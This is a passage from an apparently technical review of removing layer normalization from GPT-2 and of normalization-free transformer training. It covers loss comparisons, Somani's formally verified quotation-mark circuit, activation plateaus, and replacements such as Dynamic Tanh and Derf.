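The small increase in loss does not justify the original claim by Baroni and colleagues that LN "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling", because the experiment changes the weights as well as the normalization. The losses for GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText make the problem visible:

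| | With LN | With fixed scales |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 3.10 | NaN, or far above 20 |
| Weights after removal and fine-tuning | not reported | 3.08 |

The first row shows that the original weights rely on LN. Heimersheim acknowledges in a footnote that the model "absolutely does not work" when LN is removed without fine-tuning, but considers it a good sign that the model adapts so easily. The bottom-right entry shows only that LN is replaceable, not that the original model makes little use of it.

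The original and fine-tuned models handle the first token differently. In the middle layers of the original GPT-2 Medium, LN divides the first token's vector by a number roughly seven times larger than the one it uses for most other tokens. Without this, the vector would be so large that it would dominate any computation that used it. After fine-tuning, the LN-free model does not need this correction because its first-token vector never grows.

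*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* concludes that a penalty on scale can take over part of the final normalization's stabilizing role during training.

The broad claim may still be partly right, because LN could be important for keeping vectors at a workable size while contributing little to the model's reasoning about text. The collapse with fixed scales is consistent with this, since errors in size that build up from layer to layer could cause it on their own. Confidence neurons use LN to pass on information about context, but the known ones have little effect on the loss.

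A more direct test would keep the original weights and all the LN layers, but divide each token's vector by the σ of another token at the same layer. The test should exclude the first token and end-of-text tokens, whose σ is unusually large. This would keep the typical amount of rescaling the same and change only which σ each token gets. If the loss barely rose, the original model could not be relying much on differences in σ between ordinary tokens.

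The ease of recovery also needs a baseline, such as how well GPT-2 Small recovers from losing one of its MLPs. If 300 steps of fine-tuning again brought the loss to within 0.07 nats of the control, few people would conclude that the MLP had done nothing, and the recovery from losing LN would look less informative too. If the model recovered much less well, the easy recovery that Heimersheim considers a good sign would be stronger evidence that the fine-tuned model still works like the original.

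Baroni and colleagues have since narrowed their claim twice. Their earlier claim was about what LN does. In an abstract for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, they instead say that LN is not essential at inference for comparable performance in language modelling. In the 2026 conference version, they limit this claim to "these models", meaning the GPT-2 family.

The final wording fits the evidence but is easy to misread. The released GPT-2 checkpoints still need LN at inference, and only the fine-tuned models can run without it.

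### Does it matter if the models differ?

Heimersheim says nobody knows whether findings from an LN-free model transfer to the original, but argues that the model is worth studying anyway because the main goal is to understand *any* capable language model in full mechanistic detail. An LN-free GPT-2 Small would meet that goal, and insights that also apply to larger models with LN would be "a bonus".

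GPT-2 without layer normalization is suitable for studying how a transformer can solve a task, or for testing whether a new interpretability method works. A circuit found in it is a circuit in a real language model, even if the original GPT-2 solves the task differently.

Treating the LN-free model as a subject in its own right has a drawback. Most of what researchers know about GPT-2 comes from the original, and they cannot assume that those findings hold for the LN-free model without checking. Studying the LN-free model could also give a misleading picture of how transformers with normalization behave. Someone who studied only the LN-free GPT-2 Medium would not discover that the original's first-token vector grows to seven times its earlier length.

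Baroni and colleagues allow both uses but advise caution when treating an LN-free model as a proxy for the original, since the similarity "is not exact". A researcher can search for a circuit in the LN-free model, where the algebra is simpler, and then check the finding with little extra work by disabling or patching the same few heads in the original with its LN layers running. If the effects match, the researcher has direct evidence for the claim about the original.

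## What can researchers do with a model without normalization?

Researchers can download LN-free versions of all four GPT-2 sizes, but few published studies have used such models. The most ambitious, *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, built its own LN-free model to prove claims about a small circuit. Another study used an LN-free GPT-2 to test whether a puzzling pattern in the model's responses depends on normalization.

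### The released models

Baroni and colleagues published LN-free versions of GPT-2 Small, Medium, Large and XL on Hugging Face, along with the vanilla controls.

Heimersheim's five earlier versions of GPT-2 Small are also available, but their files still contain LN layers. Apollo Research packaged them this way so that they could run on Hugging Face's standard GPT-2 code, which always applies LN. Otherwise, Apollo would have had to ship custom code that users would need to trust and run on their own machines.

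The 24 fixed-scale layers inside the blocks are already folded into the neighbouring weights, so the standard LN has to do nothing at those points. Apollo Research set its constant $\epsilon$ to $10^{12}$, its gain to $10^6$ and its bias to 0, which gives

$$10^6\cdot\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+10^{12}}}\;\approx\;x-\mu.$$

Even a variance of 10,000 changes the square root by only five parts in a billion. The released weights use 32-bit numbers, which are not precise enough to represent such a small change, so the formula effectively divides by a constant. It still subtracts the mean, but this makes no difference because the folded weights already cancel the mean.

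The final LN can't be folded in this format. GPT-2 has *tied embeddings*: it uses the same matrix to look up each token's vector at the input and to compute the logits at the output. Folding the final gain into that matrix would therefore also change every input vector. The standard code also has no place for a bias after the unembedding. The final layer therefore keeps a learned gain and bias, and the huge $\epsilon$ makes it an affine map. Software that stores the two matrices separately can fold this layer too.

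This packaging can fail in other software. TransformerLens, an interpretability library, overwrites $\epsilon$ when it loads a model. With the usual tiny $\epsilon$, each LN layer would start normalizing again and multiply the result by its gain of $10^6$. Apollo Research's model card includes code that either restores the large $\epsilon$ or replaces the LN layers with identity functions. With the second option, users should also set the library's normalization type to "none", because otherwise a function that scales components' cached contributions gives wrong results.

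### Simpler links between features

Without LN, one feature's effect on another through an MLP has a simple form. Suppose the vector $x$ entering an MLP is a sum of features, where feature $i$ has activity $f_i$ and direction $d_i$. A transcoder, which stands in for the MLP, has its own features. If feature $j$ reads the vector with weights $e_j$ and a bias $b_j$, its activity is

$$f_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i (e_j\cdot d_i)\,f_i+b_j\Big),$$

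where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each $e_j\cdot d_i$ is a constant that a researcher can compute from the weights without running the model on any text. In a model with LN, the sum is also divided by $\sigma(x)$, which depends on every feature present.

For example, suppose feature $j$ has a bias of −1 and takes input from two earlier features with weights 2 and −1. If their activities are 3 and 2, the weighted sum is 4 and feature $j$ has an activity of 3. LN divides the weighted sum by σ, so the activity is still 3 when σ is 1. But if an unrelated feature, with $e_j\cdot d_i=0$, raises σ to 2, the activity falls to 4/2 − 1 = 1, and if it raises σ to 4, the activity falls to 0. In an LN-free model, the unrelated feature would not change feature $j$'s activity in this way.

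The formula is only as accurate as the features, which never reproduce $x$ perfectly.

Attention remains complicated. The score that decides how much token $s$ attends to token $t$ multiplies a query by a key, so written in features it becomes a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score}(s,t)=\sum_{i,k} f_i(s)\,f_k(t)\;d_i^{\top}M\,d_k.$$

Here $M$ combines the head's query and key matrices. With 20 active features at each token, one score has 400 terms. Softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores of all the other visible tokens, and the head multiplies these weights by the values. Removing LN makes the coefficients constant but doesn't remove any of these products.

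### A model built for proofs

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Neel Somani wanted to prove statements about a circuit rather than only test them on examples. This can be done with a solver, a program that takes a precise statement and tries to prove it or find a counterexample. One such statement is that no prompt in a given set makes the circuit choose the wrong quotation mark.

Solvers work best with linear arithmetic and functions made of a few linear pieces. LN fits poorly because it contains a square root and a division. Softmax and GPT-2's activation function are also unsuitable, so Somani replaced them with sparsemax and LeakyReLU, which are both piecewise linear. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant.

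Somani first designed BandNorm, a piecewise-linear substitute for normalization. It subtracts the mean, separates the positive and negative parts of the vector, and adjusts the total size of each part. It then recombines them, centres the result again and applies a gain and bias. Simpler designs had failed because some let the residual stream grow and others limited each coordinate so tightly that they destroyed useful variation.

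BandNorm trained successfully, but it raised the loss much more than removing LN did. The table compares four models about the size of GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better.

| Model | OpenWebText loss | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 design | 3.134 | 52.98 |
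| BandNorm in place of LN | 3.318 | 61.89 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, with LN | 3.197 | 57.19 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, after LN removal | 3.206 | 52.51 |

The LN-free model's 0.0087-nat rise in OpenWebText loss may understate how much removing LN increases loss, because the model trained for 5,000 more steps than the one it came from. The WikiText-103 results support this suspicion, since perplexity there fell by the equivalent of 0.085 nats, and the extra training is a more likely cause than the removal of LN.

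The layers also needed very different constants. The fixed scales rose from about 0.031 in the early layers to 0.303 near the output.

After LN was removed, Somani folded every fixed-scale layer into the next set of weights and checked that the model still produced the same outputs. When Somani folded the weights in 64-bit arithmetic and compared the models in 32-bit, the largest difference in any logit was 0.000066. The two versions always ranked the same token first, and their losses differed by 0.00004, which is over 200 times smaller than the measured increase from removing LN. An earlier test in a 16-bit format had shown large differences because folding changes the order of the calculations, and the format's two or three significant digits made the resulting rounding errors large.

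### How far can the last vector move?

Somani wanted to prove, among other properties, that small errors in the final residual vector would not change the circuit's decision. Without a final LN, this property has an exact formula.

Let $r$ be the last residual vector, and let the logit of token $t$ be $u_t\cdot r+b_t$. Suppose the circuit chooses token $y$, which leads token $t$ by a margin $m_t$. Now change every coordinate of $r$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The change that hurts $y$ most moves each coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction favours $t$, and it reduces the margin by

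$$\varepsilon\,\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The decision is therefore safe as long as $\varepsilon$ is smaller than

$$\rho=\min_{t\neq y}\frac{m_t}{\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1}.$$

Suppose there is one competitor, the margin is 0.3, and $u_y-u_t=(3,-1,0,2)$. The absolute values add up to 6, so the radius is 0.3/6 = 0.05. Moving the coordinates by (−0.05, +0.05, 0, −0.05) reduces the margin by 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.3, which produces a tie, and no smaller change can do this.

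The formula needs only the margins and the unembedding weights, so researchers don't have to search over possible errors. With a real final LN, σ would affect the decision only because LN adds its bias after dividing. The division itself can't change which of two logits is larger, because σ is positive. For RMSNorm without a bias, there is an equally simple exact formula.

With the bias included, we can still get a safe lower bound. Changing every coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$ changes σ by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $v$ be $u_y-u_t$ with the gain and mean subtraction folded in, and let $c$ be the part of the margin that comes from the LN bias. If the unembedding has no bias of its own, the decision is safe against token $t$ whenever

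$$\varepsilon<\frac{\sigma(r)\,m_t}{\lVert v\rVert_1+|c|}.$$

For this property, removing the final LN mainly makes a conservative bound exact. Removal helps more in the rest of the circuit, where the solver would otherwise have to handle a square root and a division in every layer that uses them.

### Where BandNorm leaves a proof unfinished

Somani directly tested whether removing normalization helps, using a model with only about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The model learned to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and between two types of closing bracket. Each task had 128 possible inputs.

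Somani tried to prove four properties of each circuit:

- It agrees with a simple reference program on every input.
- Changing irrelevant parts of the input does not change its decision.
- Every connection (or "edge") in the circuit matters for at least one input.
- Small errors in the final residual vector do not change the decision.

A first model with BandNorm passed all four tests on both tasks, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 for the last test. But when Somani trained another model with the same intended design, the verifier returned "unknown" for the last test at $\varepsilon$ values of 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.001. A matching model without normalization passed at all four values.

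The result was "unknown" because the verifier proved robustness within only one linear piece of BandNorm at a time, and for 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, a small error could cross into another piece. Nobody found an error that changed a decision, so "unknown" does not mean that BandNorm made the decision fragile. A verifier that also checked the neighbouring pieces might have finished the proof. The result also depends on the training run, since one BandNorm model passed and another did not.

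Removing normalization also made the statements shorter. The table gives the approximate number of assertions (the individual conditions given to the solver) for each edge in the quotation-mark circuit.

| Circuit | Assertions per edge | All four properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| BandNorm, five edges | 113,000 | No |
| No normalization, five edges | 66,000 | Yes |
| No normalization, attention replaced by programs | 31,000 | Yes |

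The first two circuits have the same five edges, so the 42% reduction is a fair measure of what removing BandNorm saved. The last circuit has different edges, so comparisons with it are less exact. All these figures concern BandNorm, so they don't show how much harder ordinary LN would have been for the solver.

### A verified circuit at the scale of GPT-2

Removing LN was not enough to make verification practical in the GPT-2-scale model, because the products of queries and keys remained, and each involved vectors with 768 coordinates. Somani also had trouble finding a small circuit that was always right. The best small quotation-mark circuit, with 17 edges, failed on one of 512 new prompts. The bracket circuit got all 512 right only when it kept all 144 attention heads.

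Somani therefore built a circuit instead of looking for one. The task was again to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark, this time on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half requiring each mark. In two attention heads, Somani replaced the learned queries and keys with short programs that set where the head attends based on the tokens and their positions. The attention pattern is then fixed for any given prompt, so each head's output is a linear function of its input vectors.

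Fine-tuning the whole model after this change restored the right answers, but the model learned to get by without the programs. Removing both of them did not change its decisions. In the next attempt, Somani froze every weight outside the two heads, so that training could not create a new route around them. The resulting model chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts, and one of the two heads turned out to be unnecessary. The final circuit has three edges:

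$$\text{embedding}\;\to\;\text{first MLP}\;\to\;\text{program head in block 7}\;\to\;\text{logits}.$$

The first MLP appears to build features for the type of quotation mark, and the head copies the type to the end of the prompt. Somani proved all four properties for this circuit on the list. Removing any one edge changed the decision on all 640 prompts of one kind. The radius $\rho$ ranged from 0.015 to 0.036, with a median of 0.023, so every decision was safe at the chosen $\varepsilon$ of 0.01. The fixed scales near the output of the full model were about 0.3, so an error of 0.01 is about 3% of the typical spread of a coordinate there.

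Verifying all 1,280 prompts took 67 seconds. An earlier method needed about 494 seconds just to write out the conditions for one prompt, so doing that for all of them would have taken more than a week. The faster method works through each prompt in exact fractions. A given prompt fixes the program's choice and the linear piece that each LeakyReLU uses, so the calculation involves only addition and multiplication. With LN, the verifier would have had to track rounding errors, because the square root of a fraction usually isn't a fraction.

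The proof compares only two tokens on the 1,280 listed prompts, so it doesn't establish that the model closes quotation marks correctly in general. The full model might prefer a third token to either, and the solver found a short artificial input outside the list on which the circuit fails. Running the circuit on every listed prompt would have been almost as informative about its decisions. The solver mainly adds a guarantee about errors in the final vector, which can take infinitely many values.

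Somani constructed the circuit, so the proof does not explain how the original model closes quotation marks. Without either program head, the backup route in the LN-free model still gives the right answer on nearly all the prompts. Installing and training the programs raised perplexity on OpenWebText from 24.67 to 25.57, a loss increase of 0.036 nats, which is about four times the measured increase from removing LN.

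### Do activation plateaus depend on LN?

Heimersheim (2024) mentioned that Giorgi Giglemiani and Jett Janiak were already using the LN-free GPT-2 Small in unfinished work. Those results seem never to have been published. Both researchers published related papers that September, but the papers report results from models with normalization. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) used the ordinary GPT-2 Small, and *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski et al., 2024) used models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families.

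Both papers study what happens when a researcher gradually changes a vector early in the model. The researcher takes two prompts that differ only in their last word, and replaces the last token's vector in the first prompt with a mixture of the two prompts' last-token vectors. As the share of the second vector grows, the output often barely changes at first, then switches abruptly and settles again. The flat stretches before and after the switch are called *activation plateaus*. Janiak and colleagues found that the switch becomes sharper with training and in larger models, and is almost absent in untrained ones.

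Plateaus might help a model ignore small errors in its own vectors. Giglemiani and colleagues found that plateaus are wider around vectors the model produces than around random vectors with the same mean and covariance. Plateaus were also weaker around vectors they built from sparse autoencoder features, even when they chose features whose strengths and angles roughly matched those in a real vector.

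LN is a plausible cause of the abrupt switch. A mixture of two vectors is usually shorter than either one, and LN responds more strongly to changes in short vectors. Halfway between two perpendicular vectors of length 1, the mixture has length 0.71, so a small sideways step turns it about 1.4 times as far as it would turn a vector of length 1. This would make the model most sensitive near the middle, where the switch often happens.

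*Activation Plateaus*, a post from a 2025 summer research fellowship, tested this with GPT-2 Large and a variant without LN. The two models responded almost identically, although the plateaus were slightly less sharp without LN. The post also rotated gradually from one vector to the other while controlling the length, so that the starting mixture would not become unusually short.

Other experiments in the post suggest that the MLPs cause the plateaus. Holding the attention outputs constant during the change barely affected the plateaus, but holding the MLP outputs constant eliminated them. The MLPs were most sensitive to their inputs near the switch, and this sensitivity built up from layer to layer.

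The LN-free model shows that GPT-2 can have plateaus without LN. As the post acknowledges, LN could help produce them in the original model, and the MLPs could have taken over that role during fine-tuning. The post doesn't report the same test on a vanilla control, so the slight loss of sharpness could come from fine-tuning rather than from the missing LN.

An LN-free model could also make it easier to find out which neurons cause the switch. With a fixed scale, the sensitivity of an MLP to its input is

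$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{MLP}(x)}{\partial x}=W_{\text{out}}\,D(x)\,W_{\text{in}},$$

where the two weight matrices are constant and $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with the slope of each neuron's activation function. Any rise in sensitivity near the switch must therefore come from changes in these slopes, and a researcher could trace it to individual neurons. With LN, the formula has another factor that depends on the length and direction of $x$, so the neurons would be only part of the explanation.

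## How does removal compare with training without normalization?

Language models can be trained without LN from the start, but the methods that work at scale replace it with another nonlinear function. Removing LN from a trained GPT-2 leaves only an affine map in its place. Removal therefore tests what a transformer still needs after training, while training without LN tests what it needs as it learns.

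### Why training needs something in LN's place

Training a deep network is difficult if gradients grow or shrink too fast on their way back from the last block to the first. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculated this growth for transformers with random initial weights. In simplified form, passing back through block $b$ multiplies the squared size of the gradient by

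$$1+k\,s_b,$$

where $k$ depends on the initial MLP weights and $s_b$ is the average squared slope of the operation that feeds the MLP.

Every block adds to the residual stream, so with LN the stream's variance grows in proportion to $b$. LN divides by σ, so $s_b$ falls as $1/b$. An S-shaped function such as tanh also gets flatter on average as its inputs grow, but $s_b$ falls only as $1/\sqrt b$. The slope of a fixed scale never changes. With $k=0.2$ and constants of 1 in each case, the growth over 100 blocks is:

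| Operation | Factor at block $b$ | Growth over 100 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| LN | $1+0.2/b$ | 2.7 |
| Tanh-like function | $1+0.2/\sqrt b$ | 37 |
| Fixed scale | 1.2 | 83 million |

The actual constants differ between designs, so only the ordering matters here. Alekseev derived the first two cases and checked them on vision transformers, which process images. The third case follows from the same formula.

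Small initial weights can limit the growth. With $k=0.002$, even a fixed scale gives a factor of only 1.2. But the weights change as soon as training begins, and careful initialization has not been enough to match LN. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried two such methods, Fixup and SkipInit, on a vision transformer. Both needed much lower learning rates. Fixup reached 77.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, and SkipInit reached 74.1%, compared with 82.3% for LN.

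### GPT-2 with LN left out

A small language model can be trained without LN or a replacement for it. Jha and Reagen (2024), in *ReLU's Revival*, trained models with the GPT-2 Small design on 2.1 billion tokens of Python code, leaving out both LN layers in every block. They did this mainly for encrypted inference, though they also mention interpretability.

The result depended heavily on the activation function in the MLPs. With GELU, the smooth function that GPT-2 uses, leaving out LN raised perplexity from 2.69 to 3.20, a loss increase of 0.17 nats. With ReLU, perplexity rose from 2.76 to 2.94, an increase of 0.06 nats. Removing LN from the pretrained GPT-2 Small raised its loss by 0.025 to 0.067 nats with the better schedules. The datasets are too different for a precise comparison, but GELU seems to be much less of a problem if LN is present during the original training.

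Jha and Reagen link the problem to attention that is spread too evenly. A head that attends about equally to every token cannot pick out a particular one. In the GELU model without LN, 58% of the heads had an attention entropy in the top quarter of the observed range, compared with 23% in the ReLU model.

They also tested LeakyReLU. A slope of 0.01 for negative inputs produced occasional NaNs in the last layer, and a slope of 0.2 broke training almost immediately. When the slope was learnable, it settled close to zero. Somani's LN-free model also uses LeakyReLU but had LN during its main training. That suggests LN made a harder design trainable, although the two models differ in other ways.

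In *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs*, Jha and Reagen (2025) also removed the MLPs' activation functions. Training then failed with NaNs. Rescaling the weight matrices during training fixed this, but learning scaling factors for the MLP outputs worked better. Both methods leave only constants at inference. The best version reached a perplexity of 3.21, with a loss about 0.18 nats higher than ordinary GPT-2's. That may be worthwhile for encrypted inference, because the time to produce one token fell from 8.2 minutes to 4.8.

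### Dynamic Tanh

The best-known replacement is Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which Zhu and colleagues define as

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta.$$

The learned number $\alpha$ is the same for every token and coordinate at a given layer. The tanh acts on each coordinate separately and keeps it between −1 and 1. The parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$ play the same roles as in LN.

The idea came from plotting the inputs and outputs of LN layers in trained vision and speech transformers. The points for each token lie on a straight line, because LN divides all the token's coordinates by the same σ. But tokens with large values also have a large σ, so their lines are flatter. Together, the lines form an S-shaped curve in the deeper layers. About 99% of the points lie in the nearly straight middle section, and the rest are extreme values that LN compresses.

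An S shape also appears if we follow one coordinate and hold the others still. For RMSNorm without a gain, let $S$ be the sum of the squares of the other coordinates. The output is then

$$\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{(x_i^2+S)/H}}=\sqrt H\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{x_i^2+S}},$$

which is almost linear for small $x_i$ and levels off at $\pm\sqrt H$. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) proposes an elementwise replacement with an inverse square root, DyISRU, and shows that it treats outliers more like LN than tanh does.

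Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. Training loss with DyT was within 0.01 nats of RMSNorm at every size, and average scores on 15 benchmarks were the same. To get these results, they had to add a learned scale after the embedding and search for a good starting value of $\alpha$ at each size. In the attention layers, the best value fell from 0.8 for the 7B model to 0.2 for the 70B model.

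In experiments on vision models, the learned $\alpha$ closely followed one over the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so it does much the same job as $1/\bar\sigma$ in FakeLN. But replacing tanh with the identity function, which left only the learned scale, made training diverge. So a fixed scale that works after training may not be enough to train the model in the first place, at least with learning rates chosen for LN.

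### Derf and the search behind it

In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for a better function than tanh. They first varied one property of the function at a time in a vision transformer. Functions worked best if they were centred near zero, bounded, responsive to small inputs, and always increasing or always decreasing.

The most relevant property of a function that replaces LN here is boundedness. A linear function failed to train, but the same function clipped at ±1 reached 82.2% on ImageNet, almost the same as LN. Some unbounded functions also worked if they grew slowly enough. The fastest-growing one that still trained was $\operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(x^2+1)$. These results suggest that limiting extreme values matters more for training than the exact shape of the function.

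They then generated many candidates with these properties and compared them on image classification and image generation. The winner was the error function, which gives Dynamic erf, or Derf:

$$\mathrm{Derf}(x)=\gamma\odot\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x+s)+\beta,\qquad \mathrm{erf}(z)=\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^z e^{-t^2}\,dt.$$

The learned number $s$ shifts the curve sideways. Derf is shaped much like tanh but levels off sooner. It reached 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.6% for tanh with the same shift and 82.3% for both LN and the inverse-square-root function. Evidently, imitating LN more closely does not guarantee a better replacement.

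Derf did better than normalization on new images, speech and DNA sequences, even though it fit the training data less closely. Chen and colleagues measured the trained models' loss on the training set with random augmentation switched off. In every model they tested, normalization had the lowest loss, Derf the next lowest and DyT the highest. They suggest that a function with only a few learned numbers cannot adapt to the data as closely as LN can, which limits overfitting.

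Derf helps less in language modelling. When GPT-2 Small was trained on OpenWebText, validation loss was 2.94 with both LN and Derf, and 2.97 with DyT. Training loss was 0.02 nats higher with Derf than with LN. Large language models are usually trained on most of their data only once or a few times, so overfitting does little harm, and a method that mainly reduces it helps less.

*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026) provides a sharper test of this explanation, using DyT. A 64-million-parameter model trained on just one million tokens, repeated about 160 times, had a validation loss of 6.82 with DyT and 9.38 with LN. With 118 million tokens, LN did better, with a loss of 3.63 compared with 4.31 for DyT. On this larger dataset, adding strong dropout (randomly switching off half of the activations) to the LN model gave about the same loss as DyT. DyT therefore seems to act partly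 as a regularizer, which lowers loss when data is scarce but raises it when there is enough data.

### Do the replacements hold up in larger language models?

The 2026 tests are less favourable to DyT than the original LLaMA results. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 374 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (Abouzeid, 2026) tested 1-billion-parameter models trained for only 1,000 steps, or about one billion tokens. The table compares DyT with the normalization each study used. It lists training losses for the two largest models and validation losses for the others.

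| Parameters | Training data | Loss with normalization | Loss with DyT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 200B tokens | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.00 |
| 7B | 200B tokens | 1.59 | 1.60 | 0.01 |
| 1B | 20B tokens | 2.877 | 2.894 | 0.017 |
| 374M | 7.5B tokens | 3.216 | 3.299 | 0.083 |
| 1B | about 1B tokens | 3.883 | 4.201 | 0.318 |
| 64M | 118M tokens | 3.631 | 4.313 | 0.682 |

The gap is smaller in the longer runs, so DyT may simply learn more slowly at first. But the studies also used different data, and some tuned $\alpha$ more thoroughly than others, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from training length. A larger model doesn't close the gap by itself. In Verma's largest model, which has 3.78 billion parameters, DyT raised the loss on 118 million tokens by 28%. All of these runs were much shorter than a normal training run for models of their size.

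Whether DyT trains successfully also depends on the architecture. In small Llama-style models, the loss barely fell in two of Verma's six DyT runs. The failures disappeared when a different MLP replaced SwiGLU, the Llama design that multiplies two sets of activations together. This multiplication probably makes large values larger and pushes tanh onto the flat ends of its curve.

The optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) can also determine whether a replacement works. In Abouzeid's test, Derf's loss was 0.31 nats higher than RMSNorm's with AdamW, the usual optimizer, and 0.97 nats higher with Muon, a newer one. Muon made the weights grow about twice as fast, and by the end of training 83% of the values in one late layer were on the flat ends of erf, where inputs of 10 and 100 give almost the same output.

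Abouzeid then closed 84% of the gap by dividing most of Derf's input by a running average of the layer's standard deviation. This average is the same for every token, like the one Baroni and colleagues recomputed before freezing a scale. Derf seems to have mainly needed a correction for the overall growth of the stream, rather than a separate σ for each token. However, the erf still limited extreme tokens, and dividing the whole input this way made training collapse.

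Byun and colleagues instead brought back the per-token calculation. Their replacement, BHyT, computes

$$\gamma\odot\tanh\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\kappa\,s_x}\,x\right),$$

where $s_x$ is the root mean square of the token's vector and $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ are constants. Its validation loss was lower than RMSNorm's at both sizes, by 0.009 and 0.075 nats. With $\lambda=1$ and $\kappa=10$, a typical coordinate enters the tanh at about 0.1, where tanh is almost a straight line, so BHyT is close to RMSNorm with a limit on outliers. It may be a good way to train a model, but it puts back the division that interpretability researchers want to remove.

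### Are DyT and Derf easier to interpret than LN?

DyT and Derf remove one of LN's complications, that each output depends on every input coordinate through σ, but they introduce another. For example, adding $d=(0,4,-4,0)$ to the vector $a=(3,1,-1,-3)$ from the earlier examples leaves the first coordinate unchanged, but LN's first output falls from 1.34 to 0.73 because σ rises. DyT's first output stays the same because it depends only on the first coordinate.

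But contributions to the *same* coordinate do not add up under tanh. If we add $b=(2,-2,-2,2)$ to $a$ instead, the first coordinate is 5. The table shows the first output coordinate, with a gain of 1, no bias or shift, $\alpha=0.3$ for DyT and Derf, and a fixed scale of 3.

| Operation | $a$ alone | $b$ alone | Sum of the two | Actual output for $a+b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN | 1.342 | 1.000 | 2.342 | 1.667 |
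| DyT | 0.716 | 0.537 | 1.253 | 0.905 |
| Derf | 0.797 | 0.604 | 1.401 | 0.966 |
| Fixed scale | 1.000 | 0.667 | 1.667 | 1.667 |

The separate contributions add up to the output only with the fixed scale. In a DyT model, removing $b$ lowers the output by 0.189, even though $b$ on its own produces 0.537. Direct logit attribution therefore remains inexact if the last layer before the unembedding is a DyT or Derf layer.

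The usual workaround of caching also becomes more complicated, because the model must save $\tanh(\alpha x_i)/x_i$, which differs for every coordinate, instead of σ. A model the size of GPT-2 Small would need 25 × 768 = 19,200 saved numbers per token instead of 25.

DyT can also change a vector's direction. Once LN has subtracted the mean, its division changes only the vector's length, so features keep their direction. Tanh shrinks large coordinates more than small ones, which changes the direction of any feature spread over coordinates of different sizes. This could make features harder to follow from one layer to the next.

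These problems would be minor if nearly every coordinate stayed in the straight part of the curve, since tanh differs from a straight line by only 0.3% at $\alpha x=0.1$. But even in Verma's run on 118 million tokens, 23% of the values had $|\alpha x|$ above 2, where tanh gives less than half of what a straight line would. Folding a DyT layer in such a model into the next layer's weights would change the output considerably.

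### Starting with normalization and fading it out

The gate of Kanavalau and colleagues offers another route, because it can work during the original training as well as during fine-tuning. They trained eight-block models on TinyStories with RMSNorm fully on for the first 5% of the steps, while the learning rate rose. The gate then gradually closed and reached zero late in training. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* gives these validation losses, averaged over six runs for each setting:

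| Parameters | RMSNorm throughout | Only the final RMSNorm left | No normalization left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 2.154 | 2.185 (+1.5%) | 2.193 (+1.8%) |
| 3M | 1.756 | 1.783 (+1.5%) | 1.787 (+1.8%) |
| 9M | 1.462 | 1.484 (+1.5%) | 1.484 (+1.5%) |
| 30M | 1.277 | 1.286 (+0.7%) | 1.287 (+0.8%) |

The 9M average without normalization leaves out the run with the unusually high loss. The other gaps, 0.01 to 0.04 nats, are small but real, since repeated runs differed by only a few thousandths of a nat. The gap halves at 30M parameters, but one drop after three nearly equal values is weak evidence of a trend.

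These models had full normalization at the start of training, when large updates begin to change random weights, and partial normalization for most of the rest, so they are not examples of training without it from the start. The result shows that normalization can be removed before training ends. TinyStories is also a very easy dataset, and eight blocks are too few to test the growth with depth that makes a fixed scale dangerous.

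### Which benefits outlast training?

Stable learning is the benefit of normalization most clearly specific to training. In the vision experiments, training diverged with a learned scale and no squashing function, yet all four GPT-2 models could be fine-tuned to use a fixed scale at every former LN layer. The gated TinyStories models fit the same pattern.

LN-free GPT-2 models predict ordinary text almost as well as models with LN, even though nothing squashes extreme values between the residual stream and the next component. Part of the reason may be that the huge first-token vectors, which needed squashing most, disappeared during fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that LN is hard to do without because of this squashing, and *SCALAR* (2025), an interpretability benchmark that includes DyT, likewise suggests that it may be the main benefit. This may be true during training, but it applies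 less well to models whose LN is removed afterward.

Attention sinks do not seem to need LN either, since most of them survived its removal from GPT-2 Medium. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) instead trained a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA with DyT in place of normalization. This did not disrupt the proposed link between massive activations and concentrated attention the way it was expected to.

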